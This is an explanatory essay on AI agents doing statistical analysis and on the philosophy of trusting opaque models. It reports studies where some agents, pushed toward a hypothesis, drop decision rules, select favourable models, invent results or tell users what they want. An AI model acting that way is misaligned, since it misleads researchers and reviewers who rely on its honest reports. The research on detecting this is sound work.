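Suppose the model adds, "I compared everyone in the study because that is the standard approach for an experiment." The economist can confirm that the approach is standard, but she cannot tell from the calculation whether that is why the model chose it. Perhaps her prompt mentioned that she hoped the training would work, and the model would have compared only the women, or only the young, if the overall result had been weak.

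In this case the origin of the choice affects the statistics. The 95 per cent guarantee assumes that the results did not influence which comparison the model reported. If the training had no effect and the model could choose the best of five independent comparisons, the chance of at least one significant result would be

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

or 23 per cent instead of 5. Every line of the reported calculation could still be correct. To find out whether the results influenced the choice, the economist could give the model altered data, or remove the sentence about her hopes, and see whether it picks a different comparison. She could also choose the comparison herself before the model sees any results, so that its reasons for choosing no longer matter.

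## AI agents that carry out the whole analysis

When an economist gives an AI agent raw data and a question, the agent chooses which groups to compare and makes many other decisions about the analysis. Even if it reports an ordinary regression, a referee cannot tell how many others the agent tried first.

Software can save the code and output of every version of the analysis the agent ran, including those it discarded. In Burrell's terms, the opacity of the discarded versions is closer to secrecy than to the complexity that makes a neural network's weights hard to understand, because whoever has the log can publish it. The agent's reasons for choosing one version over another are harder to recover, since its written reasoning may not describe how it made the choice.

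Human analysts can reach different conclusions from the same data. In 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. In 2022, Nate Breznau and colleagues had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and the estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Such many-analyst studies are rare because they take months or years to organise. With AI analysts, researchers can run one in a few days and change a single thing, such as the wording of the instructions, to see how the results change.

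### Nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave three questions to agents built on four language models. One was the red-card question. Another, based on a randomised trial, was whether AI assistance slows programmers down. The third was whether people who watch more television news hold policy positions that fit their stated ideology more closely. The researchers fixed the estimand for each question so that agents could not disagree merely because they had estimated different things, and left every other decision to the agents.

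The researchers also varied the instructions. They gave some agents neutral instructions, told some that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and told others to look for results that supported it.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then audited the full transcripts of all 4,946 runs and passed 3,303 (67 per cent). It rejected runs in which the agent had invented results, estimated the wrong quantity or left out the uncertainty. In early trials, some agents had recalled the published findings from their training data instead of analysing the dataset.

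The runs that passed still produced different results. On the television question, the estimates ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as which other variables to include, how to calculate the standard errors and how to combine survey years. The share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported also rose between the most sceptical instructions and those that pushed hardest for support, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 points on the programming question. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made much less difference.

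The auditor rejected 23 per cent of runs with neutral instructions and 57 per cent of those with the strongest push. These rejections narrowed the gap between the two groups but did not close it. The auditing model was also one of the four analysts, so it may have shared some of their blind spots. Bertran and colleagues consider how to evaluate such auditors an open problem.

### Estimates and verdicts on immigration

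In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues returned to the immigration question with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They ran each agent 20 times on the data that Breznau's teams had used and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams, drawn at random. The percentages below weight each team or run equally.

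| | Human teams | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models fitted in total | 342 | 359 | 1,058 |
| Significant negative effect | 22.1% | 23.4% | 19.3% |
| No significant effect | 58.5% | 60.8% | 76.8% |
| Significant positive effect | 19.4% | 15.8% | 3.8% |

In all three groups, most models showed no significant effect, but the groups reached this result in different ways. Claude Code fitted about three times as many models per run as the others. It usually put the number of immigrants in a country and the yearly inflow into the same regression, which none of the sampled human teams did. The human teams varied more in the countries they studied. A fifth of them included Eastern Europe, while nearly all the agents' plans covered only a group of 17 to 22 rich welfare states. Of 174 possible decisions, 32 appeared in human models but never in either agent's.

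Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the runs with two different versions of the instructions. In one, they told the agent that it believed immigration reduces support for social policy. In the other, they told it to favour results that agreed with this hypothesis. The table shows in how many of the 20 runs the agent concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

| Instructions | Claude Code | Codex |
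|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 3 |
| Stated belief | 5 | 4 |
| Favour supportive results | 18 | 5 |

Claude Code's verdicts reversed when it was told to favour supportive results, but its regressions hardly changed. The average share of significant negative estimates rose from 18.7 to 26.0 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. With neutral instructions, many of its plans set a decision rule in advance, such as requiring a significant negative effect on at least four of the six outcomes. With the instruction to favour support, 12 of its 20 plans had no such rule, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended in a verdict of support.

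A referee could catch this failure by comparing the conclusion with the full set of estimates. Someone who read only the conclusion would miss it, as would an automated check of the coefficients alone.

### How beliefs affect the search

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found a larger effect of stated beliefs. (The title adapts the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken's phrase for the many choices open to an analyst.) The study tested agents on four questions: immigration and welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For each question, 20 agents received one belief and 20 the opposing one, and all were told to analyse the data rigorously. Nobody asked them for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, seeing its earlier results as it went, and then chose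 one of the 100 to report.

On all four questions, the reported results leaned towards the assigned belief. In the original immigration study, the average estimates of human teams for and against immigration differed by 0.028. The corresponding difference between the agents was 0.020.

According to the log of every model, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as they tried different measures and methods, and the gap widened again when each agent picked its final model. In one case, two agents found almost the same small negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with the anti-immigration belief took it as evidence of an effect. The other attributed it to differences between countries and went on to models that remove those differences. Either response is defensible, but questioning only unwelcome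 results biases the analysis toward the analyst's own beliefs.

Miao and colleagues also scrambled the immigration figures so that they had no real connection with attitudes. Agents with opposing beliefs still reported effects that differed by 0.008, and because there was no real effect to find, this gap came from the search.

Reviewers could rarely identify a mistake. A separate AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 analyses, or 86 per cent. People with doctoral-level training in statistics assessed 40 of the analyses, three to each, and a majority passed 31. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, so a pass is fairly weak evidence that an analysis was sound. They also saw only a summary of the chosen model, as readers of a journal would, and could not have learned about the other 99 from it.

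These results seem to conflict with those of Alizadeh and colleagues, who found no clear effect of a stated belief, but differences between the experiments could explain this. Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs and made each agent pick one result from 100, which left plenty of room for selection. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none and counted every model. They also had only 20 runs in each group. Five verdicts of support out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 9 to 49 per cent, so their experiment cannot rule out a substantial effect.

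Samuel Asher and colleagues used 640 sessions to test whether Claude Code and Codex would search for significant results when asked. Miao and colleagues summarise this study and the one by Bertran and colleagues as showing that standard or merely suggestive instructions shifted the results only modestly, while some explicit prompts led agents to inflate their estimates. An honest researcher who makes a neutral request is therefore unlikely to get a p-hacked result, but the agents' training does not reliably prevent a dishonest researcher from getting one.

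Better models may not solve the problem. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) simulated prices at 50 hospitals before and after a merger that affected 18 of them, so they knew the true effect. They asked fourteen models to estimate it, with and without hints about which answer would be welcome. The models that were most accurate without hints often changed their conclusions most when given hints. Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable model can find more defensible ways to analyse the data and is also better at inferring which answer the user wants. This result comes from one simulated dataset, and all these studies used models that are now several generations old. Still, a researcher should test a new model for this weakness before relying on it.

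### What agreement among agents shows

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) ran 150 Claude Code agents on six hypotheses about how trading in a large American share fund changed between 2015 and 2024. Albert Menkveld and colleagues had put similar questions to 164 human teams, whose combined work came to about 27 years. The agents took 25 hours and cost $1,558.

One hypothesis concerned trading volume. Agents that measured it in dollars found a median rise of 6.1 per cent a year, while agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6 per cent. Both can be right, because when the share price is rising, the dollar value traded can increase even as the number of shares traded falls. The choice of measure accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the estimates. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the ambiguity of "volume", which a more precise question would have removed.

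The human teams' estimates had varied from team to team by about the standard error of a typical analysis. The interquartile range of the agents' estimates was between 0.6 and 15 times the median standard error, depending on the hypothesis, and more than three times for four of the six hypotheses. By this rough comparison, the agents disagreed with each other at least as much as the human teams did.

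But the agents used fewer methods than the human teams. All 150 agents fitted a trend line by ordinary regression, while 58 per cent of the human teams had worked with relative changes. The instructions may have steered the agents towards a trend line. Methods also varied by model. 87 per cent of the agents running on Claude Sonnet used one family of measures for market efficiency, while every agent running on Claude Opus used another.

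When Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 Codex agents, 34 of them measured volume in shares. The middle half of the Codex estimates for volume covered 1.7 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. This agreement reflected the model's tendency to choose that measure, but a researcher who had used only Codex might have taken it as strong evidence that volume was falling. The one Codex agent that measured volume in dollars found a rise of 5.8 per cent, close to the result of the Claude agents that also used dollars.

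A simple formula shows why extra runs of one model add so little. Suppose each run's estimate contains an error that all the runs share and another of its own. The typical error of the average of N runs is then

√(shared error² + own error² / N)

If the shared error is 3 points and each run's own error is typically 2, a single run is off by about 3.6 points. Averaging a hundred runs reduces this error only to about 3.0. But the standard error calculated from the spread of the hundred estimates would be 2/√100 = 0.2, making the average look fifteen times more accurate than it is.

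Wu, Fu and colleagues observed shared errors directly in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*. They gave three versions of Claude data from a published study of an eye disease and repeated every task three times in separate sessions, for 27 runs in all. Within a version, the same coding errors recurred in independent repetitions, including errors in the rule for which patients belonged in an analysis. A good written plan did not guarantee correct code. Anyone who accepted a result because three runs agreed would have accepted some of these errors.

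Agents that have seen one another's work provide even weaker evidence. Gao and Xiao had their agents revise their analyses after written reviews from other agents. Of the agents, 42 per cent changed a measure, but the estimates remained about as spread out as before. The agents then read the five reports with the highest ratings. Among those that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87 per cent switched to shares, while 68 per cent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. On some hypotheses the estimates converged, largely because agents copied the measure in the top reports.

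Repeated runs are still useful because a single run can be a fluke. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) reports 480 attempts by six models to study reappointments to public bodies in New Brunswick, Canada. Even attempts with identical settings gave different estimates, mostly because of differences in data preparation, such as how the code sorted records or handled missing values. Cui and Alexander recommend several independent runs with models from at least two companies. When such runs agree, the result probably does not depend on chance or on one model's tendencies. It may still depend on an assumption common to all the models, since they learned from much of the same text.

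### Repeating the analysis

The simplest remedy is for someone else to run the agent's code on the same data. This catches invented numbers and results that the agent copied incorrectly. It cannot catch selective reporting, because a regression that the agent picked from the 100 it ran will still reproduce.

Reproducing results from a paper's written description is harder than working from its code. Alizadeh and colleagues asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 paper on immigration and welfare attitudes. With the original code, both matched essentially all of them. With only the methods section, Claude Code got the right sign and level of significance for 69 per cent and Codex for 78 per cent, but they matched the exact figures for about 1 per cent or fewer. Adding the regression formula raised the share with the right sign and level of significance above 90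 per cent for both.

Most of the remaining errors came from choices the paper had not described, such as how to classify education and whom to count as self-employed. The agents had to guess, and their guesses differed from run to run. An author can learn from such a failure which details to add. Bertran and colleagues suggest using agents similarly to test how much published findings depend on the choices a paper left out. When they gave their agents one human team's description of its red-card analysis, the new estimates clustered around the team's own, so the omitted details made little difference.

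### Disclosing prompts and logs

Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish the exact prompts along with the code and data. A reader could then see whether a researcher had asked for supportive results. The prompts would not reveal a search like the one Miao and colleagues observed, where the agent was told to be rigorous and chose its final model after seeing 100 results. A reader would need the log of what the agent ran to see that search.

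The final script and report contain much less. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) used language models to extract 3,946 decisions, about 18 per analysis, from the scripts of 204 of the AI analyses of the red-card data and 19 of the human teams' analyses. The written reports alone were enough to recover about 64 per cent of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53 per cent in the human ones. Some 7 to 9 per cent were nowhere in the text, and presumably many others were too vague to identify. By this measure, the AI analysts described their final analyses at least as fully as people did, but a final script usually leaves out what the analyst tried and dropped.

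Even when complete logs are required, a researcher can run twenty sessions and publish only the log of the one she liked. Preregistering the number of sessions would make this harder, as would having a journal or data archive run the agent.

### Running the whole multiverse

In a multiverse analysis, the researcher runs every defensible version of the analysis and reports the spread of results, so readers no longer need to know why she preferred one version. The number of versions multiplies with each added choice, so five choices with three options each produce 3⁵ = 243 regressions.

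Gao and Xiao built a system of AI agents that reproduces the analyses in published papers and tests alternatives to them. One agent lists the possible analytical choices. A second rates every option as valid, questionable or invalid, and decides how to calculate the p-values before anyone has seen an estimate. A third runs the combinations of options, and a fourth checks the third's code. Across ten papers from a leading management journal, the system reproduced the original estimates and ran 1,755 alternatives, at a median cost of $56 per paper.

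A published finding survived an alternative analysis if the alternative produced an effect in the same direction that was significant at the 5 per cent level. The share survived ranged from none, in two papers, to 78 per cent for one outcome in another. The direction of an effect was usually more robust than its significance. For one paper, 95 per cent of the alternatives matched the published direction, but only 3 per cent were also significant. For another, the finding survived 58 per cent of the alternatives that used the published definition of the outcome and 2 per cent of those that used a different one. The published papers mostly did not discuss the choices that mattered most.

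A low survival rate does not show that a paper is wrong. An alternative may fail only because it gives a less precise estimate, and some valid options suit a question better than others. Agents also make mistakes when they build the multiverse. The checking agent found five serious errors in the code, including a procedure that another agent had wrongly labelled a randomisation test.

An option that nobody lists cannot appear in the results. When Bertran and colleagues sorted 1,120 of their agents' decisions in the red-card analysis into categories fixed beforehand, a third did not fit. In the immigration study, a multiverse built by the two agents would omit the 32 decisions that only human teams made.

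### Measuring how unusual a result is

Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, for where a reported result falls among the possible analyses. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how often new data would give a result this extreme if there were no effect. An m-value keeps the data fixed and asks how often another acceptable analysis would:

m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t)

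Here t is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from those that pass review. If 60 of 4,000 analyses give an effect at least as negative as the reported one, the smaller probability is 0.015 and m is 0.03.

The researchers estimated m-values for the immigration question from 4,392 analyses by agents with positive, negative and neutral views of immigration. The analyses cost about $100 in total. The range containing the middle 95 per cent of the effects was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of method added more uncertainty than the sampling of respondents did.

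Of the analyses that human teams reported, 13.5 per cent had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5 per cent expected for random draws from the agents' analyses. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents had not tried, so some may have low m-values only because people and agents work differently. An m-value also cannot identify the correct analysis. If most agents made the same mistake, an analysis that avoided it could have a very low m-value.

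### Keeping a decision record

Multiverse results leave out the order in which a researcher and an agent made their choices. Trattner's *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (PLOS Biology, 2026) points out that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped. It proposes keeping a short record during the work so that others can check those choices.

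In the immigration study, for example, an entry might record that the number of immigrants had given a negative effect, that the agent then suggested switching to the yearly inflow, and that the researcher agreed. The code alone would show only the second measure, but with the entry a referee would know that the switch came after an unwelcome result and could ask for both versions.

Few papers contain anything like this. UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking* describes a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. These papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested or which suggestions the researchers had accepted, rejected or revised. *Disclosure is not documentation* notes that a short statement can satisfy a journal's rules without describing how the researchers used the tool.

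The record has to be short enough for people to keep. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* says that logging every interaction is neither practical nor necessary, but recommends publishing the exact prompt when readers need it to evaluate the work. For an AI analyst, software can save the full log automatically, and the researcher can add the few decisions she made or approved.

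Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, argues that journals cannot enforce disclosure rules because no detector can reconstruct how an author worked. Dishonest authors can leave the disclosure box unchecked, so only honest ones have to explain themselves. A decision record has the same weakness, since a researcher can omit an entry or write the whole record afterwards. A multiverse analysis does not depend on the researcher's honesty in this way, because a referee who has the data and the question can run one without asking what the researcher tried.

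## Whether a result can be justified without inspecting the reasoning

A referee who reruns an AI agent's regressions can check the result without knowing why the agent chose them. Philosophers disagree about how much this kind of check can justify, and about when researchers also need to understand how a system reached its output.

Suppose an economist has survey data on household wealth in 1,000 of a country's 20,000 towns and villages. She trains a neural network to predict wealth from satellite images, then uses it to map wealth in the other 19,000. The network is accurate on surveyed places held out of training, but nobody knows which features of the images it uses.

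### Computational reliabilism

According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer understands that process. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an expert bird-watcher who recognises a flycatcher at once. The expert cannot describe the mental steps but is nearly always right, so on this view the belief is justified. A novice who guesses correctly has no justification.

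Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, applies this idea to algorithms under the name "computational reliabilism". The argument has three premises:

1. A researcher is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable.
2. An algorithm is reliable if it tends to produce true outputs.
3. Researchers can judge whether it does from evidence outside the algorithm.

If the premises are true, the economist can be justified in believing her map without knowing how the network made it.

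Durán describes three types of outside evidence, which he calls reliability indicators. The first is technical performance, such as accuracy on held-out data. The second is the expert knowledge and established theory that researchers build into the algorithm. The third is debate and testing by other scientists. For example, a system called BenevolentAI identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against viruses. Its proponents largely accepted the warning, and further laboratory tests supported their proposal. In Durán's view, this debate helped establish when the system's outputs deserved belief.

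For Durán, accuracy alone does not justify believing a result. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people convicted of crimes or wanted for them from everyone else. It reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that the original result did not come from overfitting. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that someone was a criminal because of their face. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used none of what researchers know about them.

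The economist is in a better position, because satellite images show roofs, roads and other things related to wealth. But she does not know whether the network uses them. Durán also leaves open how to weigh conflicting indicators, so two researchers could both accept computational reliabilism and still disagree about her map.

### Which cases a track record covers

Every prediction belongs to many classes of cases, and a process can be reliable for one class and unreliable for another. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set out this "generality problem" for reliabilism in 1998.

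Suppose half of the places on the map are towns with an average wealth score of 70, and half are villages with an average of 30. The variance within each group is 100, so the variance across all places is 100 + 20² = 500. A network that could only tell towns from villages would predict 70 for every town and 30 for every village. Its score for the whole country would be

R² = 1 − 100/500 = 0.8

Among villages alone, R² would be 1 − 100/100 = 0, meaning the network does no better than guessing the average. The economist could truthfully report that her network predicts the wealth of places well, although it cannot tell a poor village from a less poor one.

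Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only in some settings. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' judgement.

The economist can follow this advice by testing her network on villages separately. She may then want to separate north from south and dry regions from wet ones, but with about 500 surveyed villages she will soon run out of test cases. After that, she needs another reason to think the remaining differences do not matter.

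Knowing how the network works could help predict failures that a record of successes doesn't reveal. Smart and colleagues mention that dragonflies find water by the polarised light it reflects, and often land in pools of oil because oil polarises light more strongly. Someone could watch thousands of successful landings on water without discovering this danger, but a biologist who knew what the insects respond to could predict it.

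Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that people who act on an algorithm's results need reasons available to them, and that this usually requires institutions to divide the work of checking. The same applies when a researcher submits results to referees. Her network may be reliable even if she cannot show it, but the referees can judge only the evidence she gives them.

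### Believing a result and acting on it

Smart and colleagues think reliability can justify believing a model's output, so calls for explanations may be misplaced when the only question is whether to believe it. But they argue that decisions with serious consequences for people also need a moral justification. The people affected must be able to contest the decision, and someone must be accountable for it. A defendant with a high risk score from COMPAS, for example, cannot give the program new information about their circumstances.

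If a ministry used the map to allocate aid, a village that had just lost its harvest to a flood would have the same problem. A readable model would not solve it, because a published rule such as "help villages with few metal roofs" would also ignore the flood. Smart and colleagues therefore recommend human procedures that let people challenge the model's outputs, and regular checks that the model still fits the population.

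### Instruments and experts

Scientists have often relied on instruments they did not understand. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that they can also be justified in relying on neural networks, but argues that the justification must be different.

Galileo improved his telescopes without an adequate theory of how lenses magnify. A lens bends light the same way whether or not anyone understands it, so once astronomers had found the conditions in which a telescope worked, they could expect it to keep working. Other instruments apply a theory. A physicist who simulates a double pendulum cannot check every calculation but can defend the equations and the method of solving them. A neural network that estimates household wealth has neither kind of support. No physical process connects its output directly to that wealth, and engineers can write down the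 function it computes but cannot state the principles behind it or say where those principles apply.

Relying on a neural network differs from relying on an expert. A physicist may accept a theorem without following the proof, but only because mathematicians can follow it. Duede argues that even if a network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could evaluate them.

This leaves the network's test results as a possible justification, but Duede considers them insufficient on their own. Networks with equal test scores can behave differently in use, and in some fields extreme cases are so common and varied that no test set covers them all.

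His argument is weaker when researchers have a random sample of the cases they care about. If the economist's 1,000 places were drawn at random from the 20,000, the sampling justifies applying her error estimates to the whole country, and she can calculate how far off the map is on average. That justification no longer holds when she applies the network to next year's images or to a neighbouring country. An astronomer can expect a telescope to bend light the same way abroad, but the economist has no similar reason to expect roofs and roads to indicate the same level of wealth.

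### Outputs as leads

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by using an output only to suggest a hypothesis, which they then test by other means. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that opacity does not affect the justification of a hypothesis confirmed this way, though it does matter when researchers present the output itself as a finding.

His clearest example comes from the mathematics of knots. Alex Davies and colleagues suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and its signature, a number from algebra. In 2021, they reported training a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, so a connection seemed likely. They then calculated which measurements most affected the network's errors and found three that stood out. From these they formed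 a conjecture, constructed cases that violated it, and revised it. The result was a theorem that for some constant c and every hyperbolic knot K,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) × inj(K)⁻³

Here σ is the signature, and slope is a new quantity calculated from the three measurements. The terms vol and inj are two other geometric properties, the volume and the injectivity radius. Anyone who doubts the theorem can check the proof, which does not depend on the network.

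A critic could say that ranking the measurements was already a way of interpreting the network. Duede replies that the mathematicians could have found the same three by trying different combinations of inputs, and that the proof would be equally valid.

Confirmation is harder outside mathematics. In Duede's second example, a network predicted the locations of earthquake aftershocks with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for the best existing theory. Geophysicists then found three measures of stress that accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo later matched its AUC with a two-parameter logistic regression, so finding the pattern had not required deep learning. Whatever its source, a hypothesis about aftershocks needs testing on earthquakes that did not help to suggest it, because otherwise its confirmation is not independent of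 the network.

### Evidence that connects a model to the world

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, disputes many philosophers' assumption that scientists learn less about the world from a model they do not understand. The paper begins with the economist Thomas Schelling's simple model of segregation. Two kinds of coins sit on a board, and a coin moves if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind. The coins end up segregated whether a person moves them by hand or a computer program does.

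Schelling's model showed that mild preferences could produce segregation. To find out whether such preferences actually produce it, researchers needed evidence about how people choose where to live, and they obtained some only many years later. The details of the model's program were irrelevant to both questions.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. It can help doctors understand why a mole needs a biopsy, because they already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer. Deep Patient's disease predictions have weaker support because they may partly reflect which patients doctors test. The third network predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites, with an AUC of 0.91 for men when it had five photographs of each person. Its developers took this as support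 for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also picked up grooming and conventions for dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones.

The three networks are equally opaque but differ in the evidence supporting them. Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty, not opacity, is the main obstacle to learning from such models.

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, doubt that such evidence is enough. AlphaFold 2 is closely linked to a mass of protein data, but it predicts a protein's shape without explaining why the protein folds that way. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, similarly argues that scientists lack knowledge of the causal mechanism behind the patterns a model has found. Even if surveys showed that the poverty map was accurate everywhere, the economist might still not know why any village is poor.

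Part of the disagreement is about how much understanding to expect from a prediction. Sullivan thinks researchers need a general idea of which features a model relies on, and in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* she argues that a greater risk of harmful mistakes calls for both stronger outside evidence and more transparency. Her view still implies that an economist with a limited budget would usually learn more about poverty by surveying more villages than by studying the network's weights.

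### Arguments for inspection

Duede summarises the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between three kinds of transparency. Algorithmic transparency means knowing the general rule a system follows, structural transparency means knowing how its code or weights carry out that rule, and run transparency means knowing what happened in a particular run of the program. Creel argues that scientists need transparency to explain what they study and to detect artefacts, which are results produced by the tool itself. For example, if all the images of rich regions came from a newer satellite, the network could score well on held-out places by detecting which satellite took each image.

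In these terms, a complete log of an AI analyst's work gives run transparency for the code but not algorithmic transparency for the language model that wrote it.

Maya Krishnan doubts that interpretability should be a goal. People use the word for so many things that it is often unclear what would count as success, and there may be better ways to achieve the goals they want it for, such as preventing discrimination. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, responds by defining a model as interpretable to a person who can understand it to a sufficient degree. The same network could therefore be interpretable to an engineer but not to a minister. This definition makes the word clearer, but how much understanding is sufficient still depends on the purpose. Following Krishnan, the economist would do better to ask a specific question, such as whether the network mistakes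 greenhouses for metal roofs, and then look for the easiest way to answer it.

Inkeri Koskinen's argument for concern about opacity is based on how scientists depend on one another:

1. Scientists rely on colleagues' work that they cannot check themselves.
2. This is reasonable only if they can trust those colleagues, and trust requires someone who can answer for the work.
3. An opaque AI system performs steps that nobody can fully check, and it cannot answer for them itself.
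4. Existing accounts of trust in science therefore do not cover research that depends on such systems.

Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of why this research deserves trust, which is a weaker claim than that it deserves none.

Uwe Peters replies that developers can take responsibility for a system without understanding everything it does, and that explanation methods can supply some of the missing information. He adds that any conclusion drawn from observation could be wrong, so demanding full transparency may hold AI to a higher standard than the rest of science.

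Peters's reply is convincing when a person can answer for the claim that others will use. The economist can answer for a regional average because she can explain how she sampled the surveyed places and how large the network's errors were in each region. But she can't explain why the network rated a particular village as poor. If a colleague needs to rely on that rating, Koskinen's problem remains until someone visits the village to check.

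### Do explanation methods only rationalise?

An explanation method might seem to provide the missing reasons. However, Boris Babic and colleagues called the apparent benefits of these methods "fool's gold", because they offer reasons that may not be the ones behind a prediction. Fleisher restates this rationalisation objection in its most defensible form:

1. The model that provides the explanation works differently from the black box.
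2. It sometimes makes different predictions.
3. An explanation with both of these features probably does not provide much understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because scientists learn from inaccurate models all the time. The ideal gas law,

PV = nRT

relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its temperature T, the amount of gas n and a constant R. It treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another, which is false. The van der Waals equation corrects for this but is harder to use. A student who knows only the simpler law still understands why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. In the same way, LIME's straight-line approximation could ignore most of what a network does and still correctly identify what would change a prediction.

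The comparison has a weakness, because scientists understand well the conditions in which the gas law works, as Fleisher notes, but researchers lack such principles for explanation methods, as Duede points out. The economist can partly make up for this by experiment. For example, she can blur the roofs that LIME highlights and see whether the predicted wealth changes. If it does, the explanation is more than a rationalisation, although she has shown this only for the images she tried.

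Boge and Mosig want researchers to go further and test what an explanation suggests about the world. They illustrate the value of explanations with the history of scurvy. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons were an effective remedy, and the British navy introduced a daily ration in 1797. For more than a century, the remedy sometimes failed because people had boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. Scientists could explain these failures only after they had identified vitamin C. Lind's evidence justified giving sailors fresh lemons, but it could not show which changes to the remedy were safe.

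For an explanation based on AI to count as scientific, Boge and Mosig argue, it must make predictions that could turn out to be false, and researchers should test them on evidence beyond the model's original data. They use a formula by Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger for how well a hypothesis H explains a new piece of evidence E:

[P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

The result ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means that the hypothesis is irrelevant to the evidence.

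Suppose LIME shows that the network associates metal roofs with wealth. One hypothesis is that households buy metal roofs when they become richer. Another is that metal roofs are simply more common near cities, where people are richer anyway. The economist considers these the only two possibilities and thinks them equally likely. She then visits remote villages to see whether households with metal roofs are richer than their neighbours. The chance of finding this is 90 per cent under the first hypothesis and 10 per cent under the second. If she finds it, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and otherwise it falls to 0.1. Its score is therefore

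(0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8

and the other hypothesis scores −0.8. By contrast, both would score 0 on a test of whether metal roofs are more common in rich regions, if both predicted this equally strongly. The second test would therefore be no help in choosing between them, even if it came out exactly as the economist expected.

### Three uses of the poverty map

The economist might first use the map to estimate average wealth in each region. If she has a random sample of surveyed places in every region, she can measure the network's average error there and correct for it. Durán, Duede and Sullivan could all accept the result, and Koskinen would have someone to hold accountable for it. Inspecting the network might improve its accuracy, but the corrected estimate would not depend on understanding the network.

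Opinions diverge more if a ministry wants to use the map to give aid to the poorest fifth of places. Each argument implies a different first step:

| Source of the argument | What the ministry should do before relying on the map |
|---|---|
| Durán | Test it separately on villages, and ask economists and local officials whether the results fit what they know |
| Smart and colleagues | Create a way to appeal, and name the officials responsible |
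| Duede, on leads | Survey each place the map selects |
| Sullivan | Collect evidence that the features the network relies on reflect household wealth |
| Creel | Find out what rule the network follows |
| Koskinen | Make sure that someone can answer for each step |
| Boge and Mosig | Derive a new prediction from an explanation and test it in the villages |

Surveying only the selected places can reveal which were wrongly included, but not which were wrongly left out. Suppose the map selects 4,000 of 20,000 places, and 2,800 of them really are among the poorest 4,000. Surveyors would discover the 1,200 wrongly included places, but would never visit the 1,200 poor places the map had missed, which make up 7.5 per cent of the 16,000 not selected. A random sample of 400 unselected places would include about 30 of the missed ones, enough to reveal the problem but not to find the rest. An appeals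 procedure could find more of them, provided that people in the poorest villages knew about it and could use it.

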